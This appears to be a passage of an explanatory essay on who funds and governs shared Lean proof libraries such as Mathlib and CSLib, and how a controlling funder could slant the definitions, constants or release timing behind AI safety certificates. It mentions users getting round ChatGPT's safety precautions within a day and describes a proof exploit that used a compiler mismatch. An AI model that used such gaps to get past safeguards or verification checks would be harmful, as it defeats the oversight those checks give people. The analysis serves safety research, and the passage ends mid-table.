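# Neutral Governance and Single-Funder Control of Shared Verification Libraries

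## Shared proof libraries and the safety certificates that rest on them

A shared verification library is a collection of formal definitions, models and machine-checked proofs on which many separate safety certificates depend. A safety certificate is a computer-checkable proof that, under a stated model of the world, a system meets its safety specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The system might be the software on a drone, a machine that makes DNA to order or, some researchers hope, a general-purpose AI agent. Writing such proofs from scratch can take years, so the people who write them reuse existing work. For example, one group defines probability, or what it means for a list to be in order, and others import the definition.

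Shared proof libraries need maintenance, and someone has to pay for it. The main current example is a family of libraries for Lean, an open-source system for writing and checking proofs. Mathematicians built the largest of these libraries for their own use. AI companies now rely on it too, and some help fund the work around it.

### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are programs that check proofs written by people or AI systems. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) explains the usual routine in Lean. The user imports definitions and earlier theorems from a library, writes a statement and its proof in the Lean language, and has Lean check the proof. Later proofs can then use the new theorem.

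*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting as a small example. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a routine called merge sort sorts correctly. She first defines the routine and what it means for a list to be in order. She then states what she wants to prove, which is that for every list, the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. Next she writes the proof, which has to cover lists of every length, whereas a test covers only the lists that somebody tried. Finally, the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects finished proofs, checks it.

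The second half of that statement is easy to forget. Without it, a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, since the theorem would be true. Only a person who reads the statement and thinks about what sorting is for would catch the omission.

Barrett and colleagues also state that merge sort makes at most n × ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons on a list of n items. They count comparisons using a marker that the programmer places by hand on each one, and they warn that a user could get these markers wrong. The theorem therefore bounds the number of markers that the routine passes, and it bounds the number of comparisons only if the markers are in the right places.

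Lean users rarely write out a proof in full. Instead they use tactics, which are programs that find or assemble the steps. The Lean reference manual explains that every tactic has to produce a term in Lean's simple core language, which the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. The same is true of proofs written by an AI system, so the system doesn't have to be reliable. The core language is also simple enough for outsiders to write independent checkers, separate programs that recheck exported proofs. These help because kernels can have bugs too. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public benchmark of such checkers, lists several that accept the complete 112.1-million-line export of Lean's mathematics library, including one that took 63 seconds.

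The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean's kernel checks only the first. For everyday use, the chapter adds, the check is useful only if the reader believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning and trusts the people who wrote the imported libraries to be honest. Stronger procedures, such as listing the axioms behind a theorem or rebuilding the proof in a sealed environment, reduce how much honesty the reader has to assume, but they don't detect a formal statement that fails to match its intended meaning. For software, the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who extends a proof about a program to the behaviour of the compiled program is also trusting the compiler.

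### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring this style of assurance to AI systems. Their complaint about current practice is that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, they note, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet a stricter standard, and they think that sufficiently capable AI systems should too. Their scheme has three parts:

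- The *world model* is the formal description of the system's surroundings that a certificate assumes to be right. It answers questions about what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- The *safety specification* says which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

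One worked example is DNA synthesis. The specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could help make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI must verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. If the world model leaves out some way a molecule can hurt people, the certificate will still cover that molecule, even though every proof is correct.

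Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give. At Level 0, there is no explicit world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at Level 4, the models come with proofs that they are sound abstractions of physical law. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. A single certificate can mix grades, for example by combining a rigorous model of a sensor with a much looser model of the people nearby.

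They also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for n steps according to the model. Then the AI stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is equally valid in both cases, and the bounds differ only because the second model is less accurate.

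One objection is that the world is too complicated to model in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a usable model of, say, how people respond to a persuasive chatbot. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against being understandable, and suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. It is an open question how often safety could be proved under such a cautious assumption.

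### Why certificates drift towards common libraries

The main reason to share proofs is the amount of work they take. The standard example is seL4, the first operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness (here "kernel" means the core of an operating system, not the kernel of a proof assistant). Barrett and colleagues report that a drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team. The proof took more than 20 person-years and came to about 480,000 lines of specification and proof in Isabelle. Few commercial projects could justify that much work, especially if each had to start from scratch. Barrett and colleagues want developers to assemble systems from already verified parts.

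Dalrymple and colleagues apply the economic argument to AI. They argue that thorough testing costs money for each new system, which tempts developers to cut corners, while good specifications and verification methods cost a great deal once and then make each new system much cheaper to check. They also suggest using some approximate world models as modules in others, much as physics treats a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. These modules are only useful if they fit together, which is easiest when everyone draws them from the same source.

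Mathematics offers a precedent for shared proof libraries. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a 2025 workshop that finished a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how primes thin out among larger numbers. Because the theorem is old, the lasting gain was the definitions and intermediate results that participants coded along the way, which later users can reuse for free.

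Shared definitions also make certificates easier for outsiders to check. If ten developers each use a private definition of "harm", a regulator has to audit ten definitions instead of one. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that specifications every party can inspect would let rivals who barely trust each other coordinate, and they compare this with the verification behind nuclear treaties. But if a shared definition is biased in somebody's favour, it undermines the certificates of everyone who imports it, rather than just one developer's.

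### Lean, the Lean FRO, Mathlib and CSLib

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, while working at Microsoft. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so users can write a program and prove things about it in Lean. Since July 2023, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that de Moura founded with Sebastian Ullrich, has developed Lean. The nonprofit was initially meant to run for five years. According to the Lean FRO's *About* page, de Moura leads it as chief architect and also works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Philanthropists and, more recently, companies including Amazon fund the Lean FRO.

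Mathlib is Lean's mathematics library, which volunteers began in 2017. In August 2026 Rothgang, a mathematician at Bonn who also works with the Mathlib Initiative, a separate body that supports the library, counted 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. There were 770 contributors. Anyone may comment on a proposed change and 60 reviewers may recommend it, but only 28 of those reviewers are maintainers, people with the power to accept or refuse changes to the library. An earlier count, from Rothgang (2025), in *Growing mathlib*, allows a comparison over ten months:

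| | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorems | 230,000 | 285,000 |
| Definitions | 116,000 | 135,000 |
| Contributors | 650 | 770 |
| Maintainers | 26 | 28 |

The number of theorems grew by about 24% and the number of maintainers by 8%, so each maintainer is now responsible for very roughly 10,000 theorems. Rothgang already described review as a bottleneck in 2025.

The community deliberately keeps Mathlib as a single library because any part of mathematics might turn out to be useful with any other, and the parts need to be compatible. Other projects build on it, including a library of AI-written mathematics called Tau Ceti and a collection of formally stated open conjectures. When Mathlib's maintainers rename a theorem or change how something works, proofs elsewhere can break, and their owners have to repair them.

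CSLib, which its founders announced in August 2025, is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Barrett and colleagues divide the work into two parts. The first collects formal versions of the subject's standard material: models of computation, algorithms, data structures and the logics for writing specifications. For the second, which deals with ordinary code, they plan to translate programs from languages such as Rust and C++ into an intermediate language called Boole, and to generate from each program Lean statements that, once proved, show that the program meets its specification.

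The paper's demonstration is a short loop that adds up integers. The programmer states that the input n is not negative and gives a relation that should hold each time round the loop. A prototype tool turns this into four statements, and one automatic tactic proves all four. The caption says the program sums the first n positive integers, but the code adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so for n = 3 it returns 3 instead of 6. The proof is correct for the code as written, but the kernel does not check the caption. The mistake is harmless in a white paper, but a similar mismatch between a safety specification and its plain-language summary might not be.

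Most of CSLib's second part is still a plan. Barrett and colleagues expect it to have helped verify at least one sizeable real system by the end of 2027, though they call their roadmap tentative.

### Products that already depend on Lean proofs

In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, the AWS executives Byron Cook and Shawn Bice say Amazon already uses Lean proofs in its products. SampCert, an open-source Lean library, supports the privacy protections in AWS Clean Rooms, a data analysis service. Other proofs concern the compiler for Amazon's AI chips. One scientist, working with a language model, used Lean to prove the correctness of the Aurora database's protocol for repairing stored segments. These are a vendor's claims, and Cook and Bice made them while announcing a large donation to the Lean FRO. SampCert is the clearest example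 of a library supporting a product. For the other proofs, Amazon credits Lean but doesn't say how much they rely on Mathlib.

The use closest to AI safety is in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents. A customer uses a language called Cedar to write rules about which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. According to AWS, a gateway then checks each tool request against these rules. The Lean proofs are about Cedar itself. This looks like a limited version of the three-part scheme above. It has a specification (the customer's rules) and a gateway that enforces it, but hardly any world model, because the gateway checks the request and not its consequences.

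Cook told Computer Weekly that he most fears silent failures, where a gap in the policy permits an agent to do something its designers never intended. He added that formal verification removes this risk, which is too strong a claim. AWS has an analysis tool that catches some kinds of policy mistakes, but a proof excludes only what somebody thought to write down, and the gap he describes comes from something the policy's writers left out.

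None of this amounts to a certificate for a frontier AI system. No shared library of world models for that purpose appears to be in general use, though this is hard to establish and private efforts may exist. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still counted accurate and interpretable world models among the difficult problems ahead. The Lean libraries are therefore the closest existing case, but an imperfect one. Mathematicians mostly agree on what a prime number is, so a slanted definition in Mathlib would stand out. A library that had to define "harm", or describe how a population responds to a drug, would leave far more room for judgement and therefore influence.

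A shared proof library will need funding, as Lean does now, and the funder may well be a company whose own products need certificates, or a government with rivals. The question is what such a funder could decide or block if it paid most of the cost, whether the people who rely on the certificates would notice, and whether the usual remedies would be enough to stop it. Those remedies are copying the library and continuing it elsewhere, or handing it to a foundation with binding rules.

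## What counts as single-funder control and what counts as neutral governance

Single-funder control means that one funder can decide or block what a shared library contains, whether or not it uses that power. Neutral governance means rules and holdings under which no single funder, competitor or state can do so. A company that could veto any change to a library, but never has, still controls it. Unused power matters because a safety certificate can stay in use for years, and in that time the company may change its managers or start selling a product that a stricter definition in the library would rule out.

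A funder that can decide what goes into the library can add a definition that nobody else wants, but even one that can only block changes can do a lot of damage if the library already suits it. Suppose the library's definition of harm leaves out financial loss, and the funder sells an AI agent that handles customers' money. The funder can keep that omission in place just by stopping other people from correcting the definition.

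### Five channels of control

A funder can gain this kind of power through five channels:

- *Money.* The funder pays for salaries and servers, and could stop paying.
- *Paid staff.* The funder employs people who write, review or accept changes. It can set their priorities or move them to other work.
- *Seats and votes.* The funder's people sit on the committee that sets the library's direction, approves its budget or appoints its maintainers.
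- *Assets.* These are the library's name, web domain, code repository, release keys (which maintainers use to sign official versions) and build servers (which compile and test each change). Whoever administers the repository can add or remove maintainers, whatever the written rules are.
- *Recognition.* A regulator, insurer or customer has to choose which version of the library counts. If a certifier accepts only the official release, then control of that release is control over what can get a certificate, even though anyone may copy the code.

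Money is the hardest of these to judge. Any large donor can threaten to leave, so a loose reading of the definition would put nearly every library under single-funder control. A better test is whether the library could keep running if it refused the donor's demands and lost the money. Suppose two libraries each get 60% of their income from one company. The first depends on yearly renewals and has three months' savings. The second received five years of funding in advance, with no conditions. Only the first library would have to take a threat to leave seriously.

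Donors can also shape a library without threatening anyone. In 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to the Lean FRO. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the money as funding for natural-language features and a better interface between formal and informal mathematics. The gift therefore affected what the Lean FRO built next. As far as the announcement shows, the gift gave Gerko no power to keep anything out of Lean, so it is better described as influence than control.

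### Generosity, popularity and open licences

In the May talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described the Lean FRO as a nonprofit with 20 engineers, open source and "controlled by no single company". The last claim is the relevant one here, and it doesn't follow from the others. A nonprofit can depend on one donor. An open licence lets anyone change their own copy of the code, but it doesn't give them the library's name, a vote on its committee or a certifier's approval.

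Popularity doesn't determine whether governance is neutral either. De Moura counted more than 250,000 installations of Lean and more than 9,000 code repositories that depend on it, but those users have no say over which changes the developers accept. If anything, a large user base makes control more valuable, because leaving becomes harder for everyone.

The size of a contribution can be a poor guide to the contributor's power. A donor who pays for almost everything may have little power if the money comes in advance and without governance seats or conditions. But a company that contributes one part-time engineer may have a lot of power if that engineer is the only person with administrator rights to the repository.

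### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is a funder's share, which is its gifts divided by all gifts over the same period.

The sum of squared shares takes every funder into account. Economists use it to measure how concentrated a market is, under the name Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If the funders' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A single funder gives H = 1, and four equal funders give H = 0.25. The value 1/H is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

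The "elephant factor" measures staff instead of money. It is the smallest number of organisations whose staff together make half of the contributions. If three companies make 40%, 35% and 25% of the contributions, the elephant factor is two. If one company makes 55%, it is one.

These three measures cover money and staff but not seats, assets or recognition, so a library could score well on every measure while one funder holds a veto.

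### The Lean FRO's funders

The funding record is incomplete. The Simons Foundation reports that its sister body, Simons Foundation International, gave $5 million at the Lean FRO's founding in 2023, and that it provided "related support" itself, for which it gives no figure. In *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, the AI start-up Harmonic reports a smaller gift and explains that its model, Aristotle, depends on Lean to verify its answers. Amazon's gift of July 2026 is the largest in the Lean FRO's history. Amazon executives told Computer Weekly that the support is substantial and long-term, but gave neither the amount nor the conditions. As of October 2026, Lean's website lists several more supporters without giving amounts.

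| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | 2023 | $5 million |
| Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | July 2025 | $5 million |
| Alex Gerko | Mathlib | July 2025 | $5 million |
| Harmonic | Lean FRO | February 2026 | $300,000 |
| Amazon | Lean FRO | July 2026 | Not public |
| Simons Foundation, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin Foundation, Convergent Research, Beneficial AI Foundation | Lean FRO | Various | Not stated |

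Convergent Research, the nonprofit incubator that houses the Lean FRO, raises its own money from more than 30 individuals and institutions. Some of the Lean FRO's support may therefore come from donors not named on the list.

It makes sense to count Gerko and XTX Markets as one funder, because he owns about 75% of the group and ultimately controls it, according to Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*. XTX has since put more money into formal mathematics through the AI for Math Fund, which makes grants to individuals and teams. Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX jointly announced an additional $13 million for the fund. The calculation below leaves that money out because it doesn't go to the Lean FRO itself.

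The calculation can include only the four gifts from Simons Foundation International, Gerko, Harmonic and Amazon, and the amount of Amazon's gift has to be a guess. The other three total $10.3 million.

| Assumed Amazon gift | Amazon's share | Sum of squared shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.47 |
| $5 million | 33% | 0.32 |
| $10.3 million | 50% | 0.37 |
| $15 million | 59% | 0.43 |
| $25 million | 71% | 0.54 |

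Amazon's gift is the largest, so it must be more than $5 million. That makes Amazon's share of these four gifts more than about a third, and its share would be more than half if its gift were above $10.3 million.

In the last column, a $15 million gift would make Amazon the majority funder but lower the sum of squared shares from 0.47 to 0.43. The sum would fall because funding was already concentrated, with two donors having given nearly all of the known money before Amazon's gift. It would rise above its old level only if Amazon gave more than about $18.4 million. The largest share is a better first check for single-funder control, because the sum can fall while one funder becomes dominant.

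The missing amounts could change Amazon's share a lot. If the other supporters gave another $5 million between them, a $15 million gift would leave Amazon with just under half of the total. But Amazon's share of next year's budget may well be larger than its share of all gifts so far, because the Lean FRO has probably spent much of the money it received in 2023, whereas Amazon's support is new and meant to last. The force of a threat to leave would depend on next year's budget.

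Other channels of control matter for the Lean FRO too. Its engineers do most of the work on Lean itself, so Lean's elephant factor is probably one. Anyone who can direct the Lean FRO could direct Lean, however many companies use it. The Lean FRO's chief architect also works for Amazon. The organisation plans to become a foundation when its five years are up. De Moura's claim that no single company controls the Lean FRO may be true, and nothing in the public record contradicts it, but he made it two months before Amazon announced its gift. To check the claim now, outsiders would need to know the gift's amount, its renewal terms and who approves the budget.

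### Seats on CSLib's steering committee

CSLib splits its governance between two bodies. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, a steering committee raises money and guides the overall vision, while a maintainer team looks after technical direction, quality and daily development. When the library officially launched, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib launch*, signed the notice as the committee's six members:

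| Member | Ties |
| --- | --- |
| Clark Barrett | Stanford University, Amazon |
| Jim Grundy | Amazon |
| Leonardo de Moura | Lean FRO, Amazon |
| Swarat Chaudhuri | Google DeepMind, University of Texas at Austin |
| Pushmeet Kohli | Google DeepMind |
| Fabrizio Montesi | University of Southern Denmark |

As of February 2026, three of the six members had ties to Amazon, two to Google DeepMind, and one to neither. Barrett and colleagues expected the membership to change as the community grew.

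The white paper contains no voting rule, so how much control half the seats give depends on an assumption. Suppose that a motion needs four votes, a majority of all six members, and that members with ties to the same company vote together. The three members with Amazon ties could then block any motion but could not pass one alone. Google DeepMind's two members could neither pass nor block a motion on their own. Their two votes would carry no more power than Montesi's single vote, because either Montesi or the DeepMind pair could give the Amazon group a majority, and all three together could not pass a motion against it.

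If the committee required unanimity, every member would have a veto, and Amazon's extra seats would add nothing to its power to block motions. If a chair connected to Amazon could break a three–three tie, the Amazon group could pass motions as well as block them.

Whether Amazon could block a majority vote alone also depends on how one counts Barrett. He is a Stanford professor, and the launch notice lists him as an Amazon Scholar, a title Amazon gives to academics who work with it part-time. Without him, Amazon has two seats, the same as Google DeepMind, and neither company could block a vote alone. The same question arises for Chaudhuri, who also has a university post. Nothing in the public record suggests that any of the six members votes on an employer's instructions. But control is defined by what a funder could do, and an employer has some power over its staff even if it never uses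 it.

It is less clear how much the committee's votes affect the library's contents. Montesi leads the maintainer team, whose two technical leads, Alexandre Rademaker and Sorrachai Yingchareonthawornchai, have no listed ties to Amazon or Google. Kim Morrison, an area maintainer, works for the Lean FRO. People must review every formalisation and proof before it enters the library, including work by AI systems. Barrett and colleagues limit these systems to an advisory role. If the maintainers alone decide what to accept, an Amazon veto on the committee covers budgets and plans but not definitions. The veto matters much more if the committee can overrule or replace the maintainers. The white paper describes inviting new maintainers on merit but has no rule for settling disputes between the maintainers and the committee.

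CSLib's code also sits in the GitHub account that the Lean FRO uses for Lean, so the account's administrators could in principle change who can accept changes. Shared hosting is normal for a young project, and there is no sign of misuse. Still, a guarantee of neutrality for CSLib would have to cover that account as well as the committee.

### Donor-paid staff and final decisions at Mathlib

Mathlib separates funding from decision-making more clearly. Gerko's gift paid for the Mathlib Initiative, a Renaissance Philanthropy programme. His $5 million is the only gift to the Initiative on record, so his share of disclosed funding is 100% and the sum of squared shares is 1, although other donors may have joined since. By those measures, the Initiative depends more on one funder than the Lean FRO does, but it doesn't run the library.

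*Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025) is a public thread on the Lean community's chat server in which the mathematician Patrick Massot and others discussed the plan. Oliver Nash, one of the Initiative's managers, described it as a group of people whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. Its director, Johan Commelin, wrote that the Initiative's staff would work hard on reviewing changes but that the maintainers would keep the power to decide. The Initiative later opened a public list where anyone can request work. Its staff promise to consider every request, but they don't promise to accept it.

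According to Mathlib's own page, existing maintainers invite new ones, and anyone may suggest a candidate. Terms last two years, with renewal expected unless the maintainer becomes inactive or wants to leave. No funder appoints maintainers. If Gerko stopped paying, reviews would slow down and some maintainers might lose their jobs, but all 28 would still be maintainers.

The roles are separate, but some people hold more than one. The page lists Commelin and four other maintainers as Initiative staff. Rothgang, whom it lists only at Bonn, also works with the Initiative. Three more maintainers work for the Lean FRO, one for Google DeepMind and one for Harmonic. The page lists the other 18, including Rothgang, with university or research institute posts.

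No count of contributions by employer is available for a proper elephant factor, but the list of maintainers allows a rough version. The Initiative has five of the 28 maintainers, the Lean FRO has three, and Bonn, Paris-Saclay and Paris Cité have two each. Together they have 14, exactly half, so the rough elephant factor is five organisations. This probably understates the Initiative's weight, because some of its staff review changes as their main job, while most professors do so alongside teaching and research.

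Mathlib's arrangement also makes it difficult to block a change. The page describes no committee vote on each change. If one maintainer's approval is enough, a company that employs a maintainer could get a change in, at least until somebody objected, but it couldn't keep a change out while 27 other people were free to accept it. On CSLib's steering committee, by contrast, three members could block a proposal under majority voting but couldn't pass one.

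Hiring is a weak point because maintainers choose new maintainers but have no control over who employs the existing ones. If the Initiative or an AI company hired more of them, its influence would grow without a vote. The Initiative would have to hire nine more of the current maintainers to employ half of them. That seems unlikely soon, but the public rules set no limit on how many maintainers one organization can employ.

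The Initiative's use of the Mathlib name worried some people from the start. In September 2025, in the thread that Massot took part in, Chris Hughes noted that the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name. He expected most people to assume that it was in charge of the library. Nash had already explained that the Initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, not a separate entity, but Hughes's point about how outsiders would see it still holds. The thread, as archived in February 2026, contains no reply to him.

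News coverage from November 2026 suggests that he was right to worry. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement certifying a 17-million-line Lean proof by an employee of Anthropic, an AI company that isn't on Lean's list of sponsors. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, but the statement also certified that the theorem was stated correctly, which no checker can establish. Mint presented the Initiative as speaking for Mathlib and didn't mention the maintainers, who have the final say over the library. The two groups are separate organisations, as Mint says, but both have received money from Gerko, so a certifier who wanted two opinions with no funder in common would need to get one of them elsewhere.

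## What a controlling funder could change and what proof checking prevents

A funder that controls a shared library can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. But it can change the definitions used in the theorem, and no checker can verify that those definitions are appropriate. Changing even one number in a model of a braking car, for example, could greatly change what a theorem about the car means.

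### One constant in a braking certificate

Suppose several manufacturers certify their self-driving cars with a shared model of braking. In the model, a car slows down at a constant rate a. From speed v it takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is v/2, so its stopping distance is

d = (v/a) × (v/2) = v²/(2a).

The library also sets the value of a. The specification requires a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) to stop within 30 m.

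| Shared value of a | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | "Stops within 30 m" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 400/16 = 25 m | Provable |
| 5 m/s² | 400/10 = 40 m | False |

With a = 8, the kernel accepts the proof. It would accept the same proof even if every real car could brake at only 5 m/s², because it only checks that 25 is no more than 30. An independent checker would also accept the proof, because it would read the same constant. A real car that can brake at only 5 m/s² would pass the 30 m mark at 10 m/s, half its original speed.

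Both values are defensible, since a good car can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road and closer to 5 m/s² on a wet one. The claim becomes provable once the assumed braking deceleration, a, reaches 400/60, or about 6.7 m/s². A controlling funder could therefore get the certificate with an "average" value of 7 m/s², which few reviewers would question.

Raising a from 5 to 8 wouldn't invalidate any existing certificates either. Every stopping distance in the model would get shorter, so any true claim that a car stops within some distance would stay true. A few proofs might need small repairs, as they do after many updates. Lowering a from 8 to 5 would make some certified claims false, and manufacturers would find out when their proofs failed. So a controller could weaken this standard quietly, while tightening it would cause visible disruption.

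A controlling funder could also omit a term from the model without changing the constant. If the brakes take t seconds to respond, the car travels an extra v × t metres before it starts to slow down. At 20 m/s, a delay of half a second adds 10 m. With a = 8, this increases the stopping distance from 25 m to 35 m and makes the claim false. The claim holds only for delays of up to a quarter of a second. If the library's model omits the delay, the claim can still be proved, and reviewers have to notice a missing term, which is harder than noticing a wrong number.

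Users can partly protect themselves by stating the assumption in the theorem. "For every a of at least 6.7 m/s², the car stops within 30 m" is true whatever value the library holds, and anyone who reads the certificate can see the assumption. Any remaining dispute is about whether the car can brake that hard, which should be settled on a test track. But a realistic world model might contain thousands of assumptions, and nobody would read a theorem that listed them all.

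Another defence is for users to write their own tests of the model. If track measurements show that no car of this type stops from 20 m/s in less than 35 m, a user can state as a theorem that the model's stopping distance is at least 35 m. The proof would fail if somebody raised the braking deceleration a to 8 m/s². The test has to be stored where the controller can't delete it, and somebody has to pay for the measurements.

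### What a controller could do at each layer

The braking constant is one layer of a library. The others differ a lot in how well checking protects them:

| Layer | What a controller could do | Who might notice | Would a machine check catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs | Add an invalid or unfinished proof | Anyone who rechecks the library | Yes |
| Kernel | Accept some invalid proofs, or leave a known bug in place | Users of other checkers | Yes, if the other checker lacks the fault |
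| Axioms | Assume a convenient claim without proof | Anyone who lists the axioms | It would show the axiom, but a person has to judge it |
| Definitions | Define "harm" so that it leaves out financial loss | Experts who read the definition | No |
| Specifications | Drop a requirement | Experts, or people whom the system later harms | No |
| World-model constants | Raise a from 5 to 8 | People with measurements | No |
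| Automation | Make its own kind of proof cheap to write | Users with other kinds of problem | Only if the automation produces invalid proofs |
| Release timing | Delay a correction | Users who are waiting for it | No |
| Scope | Leave a subject out | People who need it | No |

Checking the proofs and axioms takes slightly more care than the table suggests. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even if it depends on an earlier, unfinished one. Lean records the missing proof as an axiom, so a user can find it by listing the axioms the theorem depends on. The list should contain no axioms other than the three standard ones in Lean's logic.

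Listing the axioms that each certificate uses works well for assumptions written as axioms. If the library had an axiom that every car brakes at 8 m/s² or more, it would appear in the list for every certificate that used it. But if the library defines the braking deceleration a as 8 m/s², the assumption doesn't appear, because a definition isn't an axiom. A controller who wanted to hide the assumption would therefore write it as a definition, but an honest programmer would probably do the same.

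Comparator, a tool that the Lean FRO built for AI mathematics competitions, guards against another trick, in which the person who supplies a proof swaps a definition. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the person who wants the proof writes the statement in a trusted file, and the other party supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sealed environment and confirms that the statements and all the definitions they use match, so a manufacturer couldn't slip its own value of *a* into the second file. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it runs the proof through Lean's kernel.

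Comparator doesn't protect anyone from the library's controller, though, because its guarantee holds only if everything the trusted file imports is trustworthy. If the library sets a = 8, both files import 8, and they match. Many users also download a ready-built copy of Mathlib to save time, and Reservoir warns that they have to trust that nobody has put different definitions in it. They therefore have to trust whoever runs the build servers too.

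The tool's documentation gives an example of something the tool can't decide. Suppose somebody asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, and expects the answer "true" or "false". A solver could answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof of equivalence would be correct but useless. The documentation therefore calls for a further review, possibly by a person, whenever the solver gets to supply a definition.

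Specifications will probably matter more as AI systems take over writing proofs. In Hex, one of the Lean FRO's own projects, people write the specifications, and AI agents write both the code and the proofs. When proofs become this easy to produce, whoever writes the specifications holds most of the remaining power. Palomar, another Lean FRO project, is a registry that publishes each verified result's exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the review comments. A similar registry for safety certificates would make a slanted definition easier to find, but somebody would still have to read the entries.

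Faulty automation mostly wastes time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), for example, lists a fix for tactics that sometimes produced proofs that the kernel rejected. But people who set the priorities for automation influence what is easy to prove. The same release made bv_decide, a tactic for problems about fixed-size binary numbers, up to six times faster on some large problems. A funder that set such priorities could make its own products easy to certify while a rival's stayed hard to certify, even though every proof on both sides would still be valid.

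A controlling funder could also decide when changes are released. The same release renamed many theorems but kept most of the old names working for a while, so that existing proofs wouldn't break at once. A funder could skip that step, or time the changes for when its own proofs were ready. It could also delay a correction to a definition. A proof checker only checks what it is given, so it can't detect that a release has been delayed.

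Decisions about scope are often ordinary. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 rules out work on a debugger for now because AI agents are already good at isolating bugs, even though users keep asking for one. The FRO also promises to turn a preview tool for AI agents into a finished product, partly because customers asked for agent tools to come with Lean. Both decisions seem reasonable, and there's no sign that a donor made them. But a funder with control over such decisions could block a whole type of safety claim by never letting anyone add the definitions it needs.

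### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Proof checking also has a gap when a proof relies on compiled code. Lean lets the user run long calculations this way, which is faster, and have the kernel accept the answer. The Lean Language Reference warns that the user then has to trust the compiler as well. The user also has to trust every place where a library replaces a function's logical definition with faster code. Somebody who controls a library could therefore undermine proofs that rely on compiled code, as well as definitions.

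In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a fault of this kind in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. A low-level text function gave one answer according to its logical definition and another when compiled. The company used the contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes 13 million lines in Anthropic's formal proof. Lean's editor showed its usual check marks, and the kernel had no bug. Listing the axioms exposed the trick, because the list included one for the compiled code in addition to the usual three.

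Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after Trail of Bits reported the problem, and fixed the mismatch itself within five days.

Independent checkers don't help with such proofs, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. This affects ordinary users too, since bv_decide relies on compiled code. The Lean Language Reference describes tactics like this as generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and vetted. That is probably fair for everyday work. A certifier could be stricter and refuse any certificate that lists axioms beyond the three standard ones, but then developers couldn't use bv_decide. The Lean FRO plans to keep investing in that tactic, so developers might give up more under this rule over time.

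### Kernel bugs in 2026

A fault in the kernel can affect any proof in any library. The serious faults are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean's developers announced at least five between 22 July and 14 September 2026, including one in the runtime system underneath the kernel. AI models helped find all five. The table also covers two other checkers: nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean.

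| Announced | Found by | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated |
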